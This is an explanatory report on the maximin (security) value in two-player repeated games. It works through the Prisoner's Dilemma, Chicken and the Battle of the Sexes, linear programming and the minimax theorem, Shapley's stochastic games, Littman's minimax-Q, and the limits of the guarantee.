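# The maximin value as a safety benchmark for learning agents in two-player repeated games

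## What is the maximin value of a repeated game?

The maximin value is the highest average payoff that one player in a repeated game can guarantee itself, whatever the other player does. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends partly on others' choices. In a repeated game, two players, which may be people, firms or computer programs, play the same game round after round and can react to what happened earlier. Researchers who design programs that learn to play such games use the maximin value as the minimum payoff a program should end up with against any opponent.

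### The stage game

The stage game is the single game that the players repeat. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) defines it by its players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a function for each player that assigns a number, the payoff, to every combination of actions. The players choose their actions at the same time. A two-player stage game can be written as a payoff table in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet lists the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

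The main examples are two stage games, with payoffs from Powers and Shoham's *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named for a story in which the police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can keep silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect).

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
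| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the column player does. Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 if the column player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the column player defects. The same is true for the column player. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The other game is Chicken, usually described as two drivers heading straight for each other. Each can dare (drive on) or yield (swerve).

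| Chicken | Dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Both are general-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Matching Pennies, by contrast, is a zero-sum game. Each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not.

A player can use a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions from which it draws its move. The natural measure of a mixed strategy is its expected payoff, the average of the payoffs in the table's cells weighted by how likely each cell is. Randomising helps in Matching Pennies because a player who always shows heads loses every round once the opponent notices, whereas one who tosses the coin breaks even on average even if the opponent notices.

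A player that knew what the other was going to do would choose its best response, the strategy that earns the most against that behaviour. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response is always to defect. In Chicken, the best response to Dare is Yield, and the best response to Yield is Dare. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection. Chicken has three. In two of them, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, each player dares with probability 2/3 and earns 4/3 on average.

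An equilibrium can still be a poor result for everyone. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome improves one player's payoff without lowering the other's. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because mutual cooperation is better for both players. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) observe in *Multiagent Systems* that the game is a dilemma because its only equilibrium is also the only one of its four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient.

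### Playing it again and again

In the repeated game, each player learns after every round what both players did. The record of all past rounds is the history. A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that gives, for every possible history, the probability that the player chooses each action next. *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1992) and *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) give essentially the same definition, though the 2026 paper also allows for players who look only at part of the history.

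The number of histories such a rule must cover grows quickly. Two players with two actions each can produce four outcomes per round, so there are 4 histories after one round, 16 after two and 64 after three. A complete strategy for ten rounds must specify what to do after each of 349,525 histories, counting the empty one at the start. Most strategies people study are much simpler. A stationary strategy, such as "always defect", ignores the history and uses the same probabilities in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A learning algorithm is also a strategy, since it turns the record of past play into probabilities for the next move.

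A player's stream of payoffs still has to be turned into one number, and Sorin distinguishes three ways of doing so. If the game lasts *n* rounds, the player's result is the plain average of its *n* payoffs. If the game goes on forever, the result can be a weighted average in which early rounds count for more. Round *m* then gets the weight λ(1 − λ)^(*m*−1), where λ is between 0 and 1 and a small λ means a patient player. The result of an infinite game can also be the limit of the plain average as the number of rounds grows. For example, against an opponent who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every round after that. Its average is 0.9 after ten rounds and 0.99 after a hundred, its weighted average is 1 − λ, and its limit average is 1, because the effect of one bad round on the average shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

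Work on learning usually uses the limit average, partly because an agent can make mistakes while it finds out whom it is playing and still have a perfect score in the long run. The limit does not always exist. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the highest level to which the average keeps returning, which always exists. Powers and colleagues set the problem aside as inessential.

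Repetition changes what the players can achieve. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and earn 3 each. In the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with average payoffs, this is a Nash equilibrium because a player who starts to defect gains a point once and then meets defection in return. Cooperation is no longer an equilibrium if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. The round before then can't influence the last one, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the start. Sorin shows that for any fixed number of rounds, each player's only equilibrium payoff is 1.

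In repeated Chicken, the players can take turns daring while the other yields. If they swap roles every round, each earns (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average. Powers and Shoham point out that two copies of a stationary strategy cannot match this. Such a pair does best when each player dares with probability 1/6, which earns each about 2.08 on average.

### The definition

All these results depend on what the opponent does, and a player usually does not know that in advance. The maximin value is what it can count on anyway. Write π₁ for a strategy of the player in the repeated game, π₂ for a strategy of its opponent, and V₁(π₁, π₂) for the player's expected average payoff when the two meet. The maximin value is then

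$$v_1 = \max_{\pi_1}\ \min_{\pi_2}\ V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The order of the two operations matters. The player first commits to a strategy, and the opponent then pushes the player's average payoff as low as it will go. This lowest average is the strategy's guarantee, and the player picks the strategy with the highest guarantee. Shoham and Leyton-Brown add that in this imagined sequence the opponent observes the player's strategy, including its probabilities, but not the action that the player then draws. In Matching Pennies, an opponent gains nothing from knowing that the row player will toss its coin, and the value is 0. If the opponent could see how the coin had landed, the row player would lose every time.

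The minimum covers every strategy an opponent could use, including those of learners, cheats and opponents who play at random. In the two games above, the payoff tables are enough to find the maximin value without searching through all these strategies. This requires only one strategy that guarantees a certain payoff and one opponent against which no strategy can earn more.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects in every round earns 4 or 1 each time, so it averages at least 1. Against an opponent who defects in every round, any player earns 0 or 1 each time, so it averages at most 1 whatever strategy it uses. The maximin value is therefore 1. In Chicken, a player who always yields earns 1 or 2 per round, and any player facing an opponent who always dares earns 0 or 1, so the value is again 1. Both arguments work round by round, so the answer is the same for ten rounds or infinitely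 many and for any of the three averages. In some games, such as Matching Pennies, the player has to randomise to get its best guarantee, and finding the right probabilities takes some calculation, in general by linear programming.

Both games have a maximin value of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player secures it by defecting, which is also the equilibrium action in the stage game. In Chicken, a player secures it by yielding, but both players yielding is not an equilibrium, because either would do better to dare. A maximin strategy, meaning a mixed strategy that guarantees the maximin value, therefore does not in general predict how sensible players will behave.

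The maximin calculation assumes a worst-case opponent without predicting that the agent will face one. UBC's lecture slides *Minmax and Maxmin* mention two kinds of agent who might play a maximin strategy, a conservative one who wants the best worst case and a paranoid one who thinks everyone is out to get it. The conservative agent may think a worst-case opponent very unlikely and still want to know what it would get against one.

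This is also why the opponent's payoffs do not appear in the formula. If the column player in the Prisoner's Dilemma received an extra 100 points whenever it cooperated, no column player who cared about its payoff would defect in a single round. The row player's maximin value would still be 1, because defection would still be possible. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an example in which the opponent's payoffs may even be unknown. The row player can choose Top, which gives 100 if the opponent plays left and just under 1 if it plays right, or Bottom, which gives 2 or 1. The maximin strategy is Bottom because its worst payoff is slightly higher, although Top would earn 98 points more if the opponent played left. It is fair to question whether anyone should play that way, but the maximin value measures only the payoff a player can guarantee.

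Ignoring the opponent's motives also has an advantage. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2011) argues that a designer should want an agent whose payoff does not rely on the rationality of others, particularly in computing, where machines fail and other people's programs may do anything. He illustrates this with a game from Robert Aumann, in which the row player's payoffs are 2 and 4 in the top row and 6 and 0 in the bottom row. In the game's only equilibrium, the row player chooses each row with probability 1/2 and earns 3 on average, but the same mixture earns only 2 if the column player always plays the right column. If the row player instead chooses the top row with probability 3/4, it earns the equilibrium average of 3 whatever the column player does.

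The maximin value has many names. Shoham and Leyton-Brown write "maxmin value" or "security level", Powers and colleagues "security value", Tennenholtz "safety level value", and Tossou and colleagues both "maximin value" and "safety value". Sorin's "minimax level" reverses the order of the two operations, so the opponent first commits to what Sorin calls a punishing strategy, and the player then responds as well as it can. With two players, the minimax and maximin values are equal by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The rest of this report uses "maximin value", and uses "minmax value" only when discussing the opponent's power to punish.

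## How is the maximin value computed?

The opponent's payoffs do not affect the maximin value, so they can be deleted from the table. Each cell then holds only the player's payoff, which the player wants to be large and a worst-case opponent wants to be small. This is a zero-sum game, which can be solved with standard methods.

The repeated game has the same maximin value as the stage game, so solving the stage game is enough. This avoids the need for a payoff table for the whole repeated game, which would be impossible to write out even for the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player has 2^349,525 strategies without randomising.

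### A game that requires randomising

In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but must decide separately whether to go to the opera or a football match. The row player prefers the opera, the column player prefers football, and both get nothing if they go to different places.

| Battle of the Sexes | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

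The row player's payoffs are 2 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. The imagined opponent tries to avoid the row player, although the real column player would like to meet. If the row player always goes to the opera, this opponent goes to the football, and if the row player always goes to the football, the opponent goes to the opera. The row player earns 0 either way, so it can guarantee only 0 without randomising.

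Now suppose the row player chooses Opera with probability *p*. It earns 2*p* on average against an opponent who chooses Opera and 1 − *p* against one who chooses Football. The opponent could also randomise, choosing Opera with probability *q*, and the row player would then earn

$$q \cdot 2p + (1-q)(1-p).$$

If the opponent mixes its actions, the player's expected payoff is a weighted average of 2*p* and 1 − *p*, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Once the player has fixed its own mixture, it therefore has to check only the opponent's pure actions, one per column, instead of infinitely many mixtures. The learning algorithm of Tossou and colleagues likewise considers only opponents who play one fixed action forever when it needs the worst reply to a maximin strategy.

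A guarantee of *v* requires 2*p* ≥ *v* and 1 − *p* ≥ *v*. Raising *p* increases the expected payoff against Opera and decreases it against Football, so the guarantee is highest when the two are equal. That gives 2*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/3 and *v* = 2/3. The row player goes to the opera only a third of the time, although it prefers the opera, because meeting there has twice the payoff of meeting at the football game and so needs only half the probability to give the same expected payoff.

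### The linear program

The same reasoning works for a table of any size. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the player's payoff when it plays row *i* and the opponent plays column *j*, and let *x*ᵢ be the probability that the player chooses row *i*. The player then solves

$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i a_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for every column } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0.$$

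This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns are the probabilities and *v* itself. The definition contains a minimum, which is not a weighted sum, and making *v* an unknown removes it. In the solution, *v* is the maximin value and the probabilities are a maximin strategy.

*Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) derives a shorter version for games with a positive value by dividing the constraints by *v*. The player looks for non-negative numbers *u*ᵢ with the smallest sum such that Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ ≥ 1 for every column. In the Battle of the Sexes, the constraints are 2*u*₁ ≥ 1 and *u*₂ ≥ 1, so the smallest numbers are 1/2 and 1, which sum to 3/2. The value is 1 divided by this sum, or 2/3, and multiplying 1/2 and 1 by the value gives back the probabilities 1/3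 and 2/3. If the value might not be positive, the player can first add a large enough constant to every payoff, which raises the value by that constant and leaves the best mixtures unchanged.

### The punishing strategy

An opponent who wants to hold the player's payoff down also has a linear program to solve. It chooses a probability *y*ⱼ for each column and looks for the lowest cap *w* on what the player can earn:

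$$\text{minimise } w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij} y_j \le w \ \text{ for every row } i, \qquad \sum_j y_j = 1, \qquad y_j \ge 0.$$

The solution is a punishing strategy, and *w* is the player's minmax value. In the Battle of the Sexes, an opponent who chooses Opera with probability *q* needs 2*q* ≤ *w* and 1 − *q* ≤ *w*. The smallest *w* that satisfies both is 2/3, at *q* = 1/3. The row player then earns 2/3 on average whatever it does, even if it knows *q*.

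Punishing can reduce the punisher's own payoff. If the row player uses its maximin strategy and the column player uses its punishing strategy, the column player earns 1 on average. It would earn 4/3 by always going to the football, and the row player would still get 2/3. The punishing strategy also differs from the column player's own maximin strategy, which is based on the column player's payoffs and chooses Opera with probability 2/3.

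The opponent's program is the dual of the player's. Every linear program has a dual, whose unknowns act as weights on the constraints of the original. In this case the weights are the punishing strategy. Multiply 2*p* ≥ *v* by 1/3 and 1 − *p* ≥ *v* by 2/3, then add the results:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2p + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-p) = \tfrac{2}{3} \ge v.$$

The *p* cancels, so no mixture can guarantee more than 2/3. We can use this method to check that a maximin strategy is the best possible, without searching through the alternatives.

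### The minimax theorem

The player's best guarantee and the opponent's lowest cap were both 2/3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that they are equal in every finite table:

$$\max_x \min_y \sum_{i,j} x_i a_{ij} y_j \;=\; \min_y \max_x \sum_{i,j} x_i a_{ij} y_j.$$

If a mixture guarantees *v* and the opponent's mixture caps the payoff at *w*, then the payoff when they meet is at least *v* and at most *w*, so the guarantee cannot exceed the cap. It is harder to show that the best guarantee equals the lowest cap. Von Stengel derives this from the strong duality theorem of linear programming, by which a program and its dual have the same optimal value whenever the constraints of each can be satisfied. Here they always can be, since any mixture satisfies them if *v* is low enough or *w* is high enough.

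The theorem depends on the players being able to randomise. If neither player in the Battle of the Sexes could randomise, the row player could guarantee only 0, and the opponent could hold the row player down only to 1, by committing to Football. With mixed strategies, both values are 2/3.

A player's maximin and minmax values are equal in a two-player game, even a general-sum one. Both depend only on that player's payoffs. With three or more players, the two values can differ because opponents who randomise independently may be unable to coordinate to punish the player.

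The minimax theorem is about two decades older than linear programming. Von Stengel recounts that when George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality and the minimax theorem were equivalent. Deriving the minimax theorem from duality is straightforward, but Dantzig's 1951 proof of the other direction needed an extra assumption. Ilan Adler repaired the proof in 2013.

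### How hard the calculation is

If each player has 100 actions, the linear program has 101 unknowns and 100 payoff constraints, which is small for a linear program. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) describe two ways to solve such programs. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow, improving the result as it goes. It can take exponential time, but rarely does. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the region and take polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, including the number of digits in the payoffs.

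Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is harder than computing the maximin value. It involves both players' payoffs, no linear program of this kind solves it, and complexity theorists generally believe that it takes exponential time in the worst case. An agent can therefore compute its guarantee in games where it may have no practical way to find an equilibrium. However, the payoff table can be too large to write down, as with the repeated game above.

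### When the payoff table changes

In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff table every round. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced stochastic games, which can have several states, each with its own table. In each state, the players' actions determine both their payoffs for that round and the probabilities of moving to each state next. A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

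Solving each state's table separately would ignore the future, since an action that pays well now may lead to a state where the player can guarantee very little. Shapley's solution was to put the future into the table. Let *r*(*s*, *a*, *o*) be the player's payoff in state *s* when it plays *a* and the opponent plays *o*, and let *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *o*) be the probability that the next state is *s′*. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks the weight of each later round. The value *V*(*s*), the largest total discounted payoff that the player can guarantee from state *s*, then satisfies

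$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}\Big[\, r(s,a,o) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,o)\, V(s') \,\Big].$$

Here "val" means the value of the zero-sum game whose table is in the brackets. The player can find this value with the linear program. Sorin's *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* describes the right-hand side as playing the game once and adding the evaluation of the new state to the payoff.

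Since *V* appears on both sides of the equation, the player starts with a guess for every state, computes the right-hand side, uses the results as the next guesses and repeats. This procedure, called value iteration, converges because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which is less than 1. If the guesses are off by at most *d*, the numbers in each table are off by at most γ*d*, and so is the table's value, because it can't change by more than the largest change in those numbers.

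For example, suppose that the Battle of the Sexes ends for good if the two players meet at the opera, and otherwise continues with γ = 1/2. The row player's table, including the future, is then

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2 | *V*/2 |
| **Football** | *V*/2 | 1 + *V*/2 |

Starting from *V* = 0, successive passes give 0.67, 0.96, 1.08, 1.13 and 1.16, which approach the exact value, 4 − 2√2 ≈ 1.17. The row player now chooses Opera with probability 0.41 instead of 1/3. If meeting at the opera did not end the game, *V*/2 would be added to all four cells, which would not change the best mixture because every cell gets the same amount. The row player would then choose Opera with probability 1/3 again, and the value would be (2/3)/(1 − 1/2) = 4/3.

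The discount factor can also stand for the probability that the game continues after each round. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* explains that every step in Shapley's original model had some chance of ending the game, and that Shapley proved such a game has a value and both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. Much later, Mertens and Neyman (1982) proved in *Stochastic games have a value* that endless games with finitely many states and actions also have a value when payoffs are measured by their long-run average, without discounting. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) note in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* that this value is the limit of the discounted values as the players become more patient. Without discounting, however, there may be no strategy that achieves the value exactly, because a player may do best by repeatedly putting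 off a risky action.

### Minimax-Q

Value iteration requires the payoffs and the transition probabilities. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), showed how an agent could use its own experience instead. Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) of what the agent will earn if it plays *a* in state *s* while the opponent plays *o*, and play is optimal from then on. After earning *r* and moving to state *s′*, the agent updates that estimate:

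$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new observation. The agent then solves the linear program for state *s*, using its estimates as the payoff table. This gives it a new mixed strategy for that state and a new value:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{\pi}\ \min_{o}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

Suppose the estimates for a state are the row player's payoffs in the Battle of the Sexes, and α is 0.1. Both players choose Opera, and *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) is 3. The estimate for that pair of actions rises from 2 to 2.1, the maximin strategy's probability of Opera falls from 0.333 to 0.323, and *V*(*s*) rises from 0.667 to 0.677.

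Minimax-Q requires the agent to see the state, its own payoff and the opponent's action. Convergence also requires that the players try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often, and that the learning rate falls slowly enough. The agent can't ensure on its own that every pair is tried, since the opponent chooses half of each pair. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman concedes that an uncooperative opponent could keep minimax-Q in a small part of the game, leaving it badly prepared for the rest. Littman had no convergence proof in 1994 and found one later with Csaba Szepesvári.

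The 1994 paper covers only zero-sum games. But the update uses only the agent's own payoffs, so under the same conditions it also finds the agent's maximin value in general-sum games. In his retrospective, Littman doubts that general-sum games can be "meaningfully solved", but his doubt is about how both players should behave, and the maximin value doesn't depend on that.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simplified two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained four agents, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's action and looks for the single best action in each state. For each method, one agent trained for a million steps against random play, and the other trained for as long against a copy of the same learner. Littman then froze the agents' strategies and tested them against a random player, a hand-written program and a challenger trained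 to beat them.

| Percentage of completed games won | Random player | Hand-written program | Trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against a copy | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against a copy | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The agent with the best record against the hand-written program lost every completed game to its challenger. It had been trained with Q-learning, which produces strategies that don't randomise, and in this game every such attack has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q agents did much better against their challengers but still won fewer than half their games. Because the game is symmetric, an agent with a true maximin strategy would win half its games against any challenger, so Littman concluded that the minimax-Q agents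 had not finished learning.

Solving a linear program at every step is slow, and Littman suggested that approximate solutions might be enough. Games in which players take turns don't need a linear program, because the agent sees the opponent's last move and has no reason to randomise. The table of estimates is a bigger obstacle, because it needs an entry for every combination of state and actions. The soccer game has 760 arrangements of players and ball, so its table has 19,000 entries. Larger games require approximations, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees when it doesn't use tables.

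## Why does the guarantee hold against every opponent, and when does it fail?

The maximin value *v* is defined for a single round, but a player can also guarantee at least *v* per round on average in a repeated game by drawing its action afresh from a maximin strategy in every round. The opponent gains no advantage from studying this player, even over thousands of rounds. No strategy can guarantee more than *v*, because an opponent who plays the punishing strategy in every round holds any player to at most that average.

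### The proof

Let *x*ᵢ be the probability of row *i* in a maximin strategy, so that Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ ≥ *v* for every column *j*. Suppose the game has reached some history *h*, and the opponent's strategy now chooses column *j* with probability *y*ⱼ(*h*). These probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far. The player's new draw does not, so its expected payoff in the next round is

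$$\sum_j y_j(h) \sum_i x_i a_{ij} \;\ge\; \sum_j y_j(h)\, v \;=\; v.$$

The opponent's memory and skill affect only the numbers *y*ⱼ(*h*), and the inequality holds whatever those numbers are. In the Battle of the Sexes, a row player who goes to the opera with probability 1/3 has an expected payoff of exactly 2/3 in the next round, however many rounds the column player has observed.

Now let the opponent draw from its punishing strategy in every round, with probabilities *y*ⱼ such that Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ ≤ *v* for every row *i*. After history *h*, the player's strategy chooses row *i* with some probability *x*ᵢ(*h*), and its expected payoff in the next round is

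$$\sum_i x_i(h) \sum_j a_{ij} y_j \;\le\; v.$$

However elaborate the strategy, it earns at most *v* per round against this opponent. It therefore can't guarantee more than *v* against all opponents.

Both inequalities hold in every round, so they also hold for any weighted average of the rounds whose weights sum to 1, including the plain average over *n* rounds and the discounted average. The guarantee extends to the long-run average because a sequence of averages that never falls below *v* can't have a limit below *v*. The maximin strategy is the same in all three cases, so the player does not need to know how long the game will last. The player also does not need to see the opponent's moves.

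### From expected to actual payoffs

The guarantee so far covers expected payoffs, but a player gets only one sequence of draws. Delgosha, Gohari and Akbarpour (2015), in *High Probability Guarantees in Repeated Games*, give the example of a sender who expects half of its *n* bits to arrive. If there is an equal chance that all of them arrive or none do, the expected number is still *n*/2, but half the time no communication takes place.

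This can't happen to a player who draws afresh from a maximin strategy and faces the same payoff table every round. Let *D*ₜ be the player's bad luck in round *t*, meaning its expected payoff given the history minus the payoff it actually receives. Whatever has happened before, *D*ₜ is zero on average. If the payoffs in the table span a range *b*, then *D*ₜ also lies in an interval of length *b*. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a sequence can add up in one direction. In the form given in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024), it implies that over *T* rounds

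$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t \ge w\Big) \le \exp\Big(\!-\frac{2w^2}{T b^2}\Big).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, solving for *w* and dividing by *T* gives the margin for the average. The player's actual average payoff falls short of *v* by more than

$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}}$$

with probability at most δ.

The payoffs in the Battle of the Sexes run from 0 to 2, so *b* = 2. For δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.10 after 1,000 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000. The row player can therefore be 99% sure of averaging at least 0.57 over 1,000 rounds and at least 0.63 over 10,000. After ten rounds the margin is 0.96, which is more than the value, so the bound is useless. Halving the margin takes four times as many rounds. Cutting the chance of a larger shortfall from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the margin after 1,000 rounds only from 0.10 to 0.17.

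The opponent can influence the row player's luck by changing how much the payoffs vary. If the column player goes to the opera, the row player earns 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing. If the column player goes to the football, the row player earns 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing. Both average 2/3, but the first varies more, so an opponent hoping for the row player to have a bad run would choose Opera. The bound already allows for this because it uses only the range of the payoffs.

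*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) proves a version of the inequality for *b* = 2 that also covers all later rounds. The margin is the same, but δ now limits the chance that the average falls short by that much in round *T* or at any time afterwards. After 1,000 rounds in the Battle of the Sexes, the row player can be 99% sure that its average will never again be more than 0.10 below 2/3. Since the margin shrinks to zero as *T* grows, the long-run average is at least *v* with probability 1.

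### Draws that the opponent can't predict

The first half of the proof multiplies the player's probabilities by the opponent's, which is correct only if the opponent chooses without knowing the player's draw. Tossou and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to opponents with no access to the agent's internal randomness. If the column player in the Battle of the Sexes can predict each draw, it can always choose the event the row player doesn't, and the row player's guarantee falls from 2/3 to 0.

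A player whose draws are predictable may do better not to randomise. In Aumann's game, where the top row gives the player 2 or 4 and the bottom row 6 or 0, choosing the top row with probability 3/4 guarantees an average of 3. An opponent who foresees the draws can answer the top row with the column that gives 2 and the bottom row with the column that gives 0, reducing the player's average to 1.5. Always playing the top row would earn at least 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the maximin strategy is a single action, so predictability does not weaken the guarantee.

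Other players fall between these extremes because they have some randomness, but too little. A player in Matching Pennies needs one random bit per round to toss a fair coin every time. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, studied a player with only *n*(1 − γ) bits for *n* rounds, where γ is between 0 and 1. They proved that an opponent who knows the player's strategy, but not its bits, can win at least γ per round on average without randomising. With 900 bits for 1,000 rounds, the player would lose at least 0.1 per round on average to this opponent.

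The opponent begins by listing what the player would do for each of the 2^900 possible strings of bits. In every round, it predicts the action that most of the remaining plans prescribe. It then crosses out the plans that don't fit the player's actual move. If a fraction *p* of the plans agree with the prediction, the opponent's expected winnings in that round are 2*p* − 1. When the plans are evenly split, it expects to win nothing, but the player's move eliminates half of them. The information that the opponent expects to gain, measured in bits, is

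$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For every *p* between 1/2 and 1, the expected winnings and the expected information add up to at least 1 per round, so they total at least 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. The player has only 900 bits, so the opponent can learn at most 900, and the opponent's expected winnings must be at least 100 coins. The player can limit its expected loss to 100 coins by spending its bits on the first 900 rounds and playing a fixed pattern in the last 100.

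No real opponent could work through 2^900 plans. A player can exploit this with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random string into a long one that looks random to anyone with limited computing time. Budinich and Fortnow consider players whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the number of rounds, *n*. If one-way functions exist, about √*n* random bits, or any other fixed power of *n*, are enough to come very close to the equilibrium payoff against such players in a long game. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers rely on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. A program that uses a pseudorandom generator has a guarantee only against opponents who can't break the generator or find out its starting string.

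Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended the result to every two-player zero-sum game in which the players have to randomise. If the players have unlimited computing power, the randomness needed for an equilibrium in these games grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a general-sum game, if each player has some stage-game equilibrium that gives it more than its minmax value, the repeated game has an equilibrium that needs only a fixed amount of randomness, however long it lasts. The Battle of the Sexes is such a game, and its players could alternate between the opera and the football. But this concerns what two players can agree to do, and a row player who wants to be sure of 2/3 against a hostile opponent still needs new random bits in every round, because its guarantee comes from solving a zero-sum game.

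### A correct payoff table

A maximin strategy protects the player only in the game the player calculated it for. Suppose the row player in the Battle of the Sexes believes that meeting at the opera is worth 2, when it is really worth 1/2. The player goes to the opera with probability 1/3 and expects to average at least 2/3 per round. Against an opponent who always goes to the opera, the player averages only 1/6. With the correct payoffs, the player would have gone to the opera with probability 2/3 and guaranteed an average of 1/3.

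Small errors in the player's payoff table lower the guarantee only slightly. If every entry is within ε of the true payoff, the calculated maximin value is at most ε too low, and the strategy's true guarantee is at most ε below the calculated value. The guarantee is therefore at most 2ε per round below the true maximin value. This matters for agents that have to estimate the payoffs while playing, like the one Tossou and colleagues designed.

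The problem is worse if the player knows the payoffs only on average and the error never goes away. In another example from Delgosha and colleagues, a fair coin decides before the first round which of two payoff tables applies for the whole game. Neither player learns the result, and they see their payoffs only at the end. Averaging the two tables and solving the resulting game gives the first player an expected payoff of 1.5 per round. But if the coin selected the bad table, the same strategy averages about −7/4 per round over a long game, and playing more rounds does not help because the coin is tossed only once. The player could have guaranteed 1 per round under either table by always playing one particular action instead. Delgosha and colleagues conclude that in such games a player may be able to guarantee less with high probability than in expectation.

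### Rounds without lasting consequences

The proof assumes that every round has the same payoff table, whatever the players did before. If an action can change later payoffs, playing the maximin strategy for the current table may lead to a very low average. Suppose that a player can take 1 point now and earn nothing ever after, or take 0.9 points and face the same choice in the next round. The maximin strategy for the current round takes the 1 point, which averages 0.001 per round over 1,000 rounds. Taking 0.9 points in every round but the last, and then 1 point, would average just over 0.9. Shapley's equation for stochastic games accounts for the effect of current actions on later payoffs.

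Running out of money is also a lasting consequence. Suppose a player in Matching Pennies uses its maximin strategy but starts with ten coins and has to stop when it has none left. Against an opponent with plenty of money, it has about a 75% chance of going broke within 1,000 rounds. The maximin value of the stage game is still 0, because it doesn't depend on how much the player can afford to lose along the way.

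### More than two players

With several opponents, the player's guarantee still holds, but it may not equal the lowest payoff the opponents can force on the player. Suppose the player chooses A or B while each of two opponents chooses 0 or 1. The player's payoffs are as follows.

| Opponents' choices | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose 0** | −1 | 0 |
| **Both choose 1** | 0 | −1 |
| **They choose differently** | 0 | 0 |

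If the player chooses A and B with probability 1/2 each, it loses 1/2 on average when the opponents agree and nothing when they don't. Any other mixture does worse against one of the two ways of agreeing, so the maximin value is −1/2. Opponents who can coordinate hold the player to exactly this payoff. They toss a coin that only the two of them can see and both choose 0 or both choose 1 depending on the result, so the player loses half the time whatever it does.

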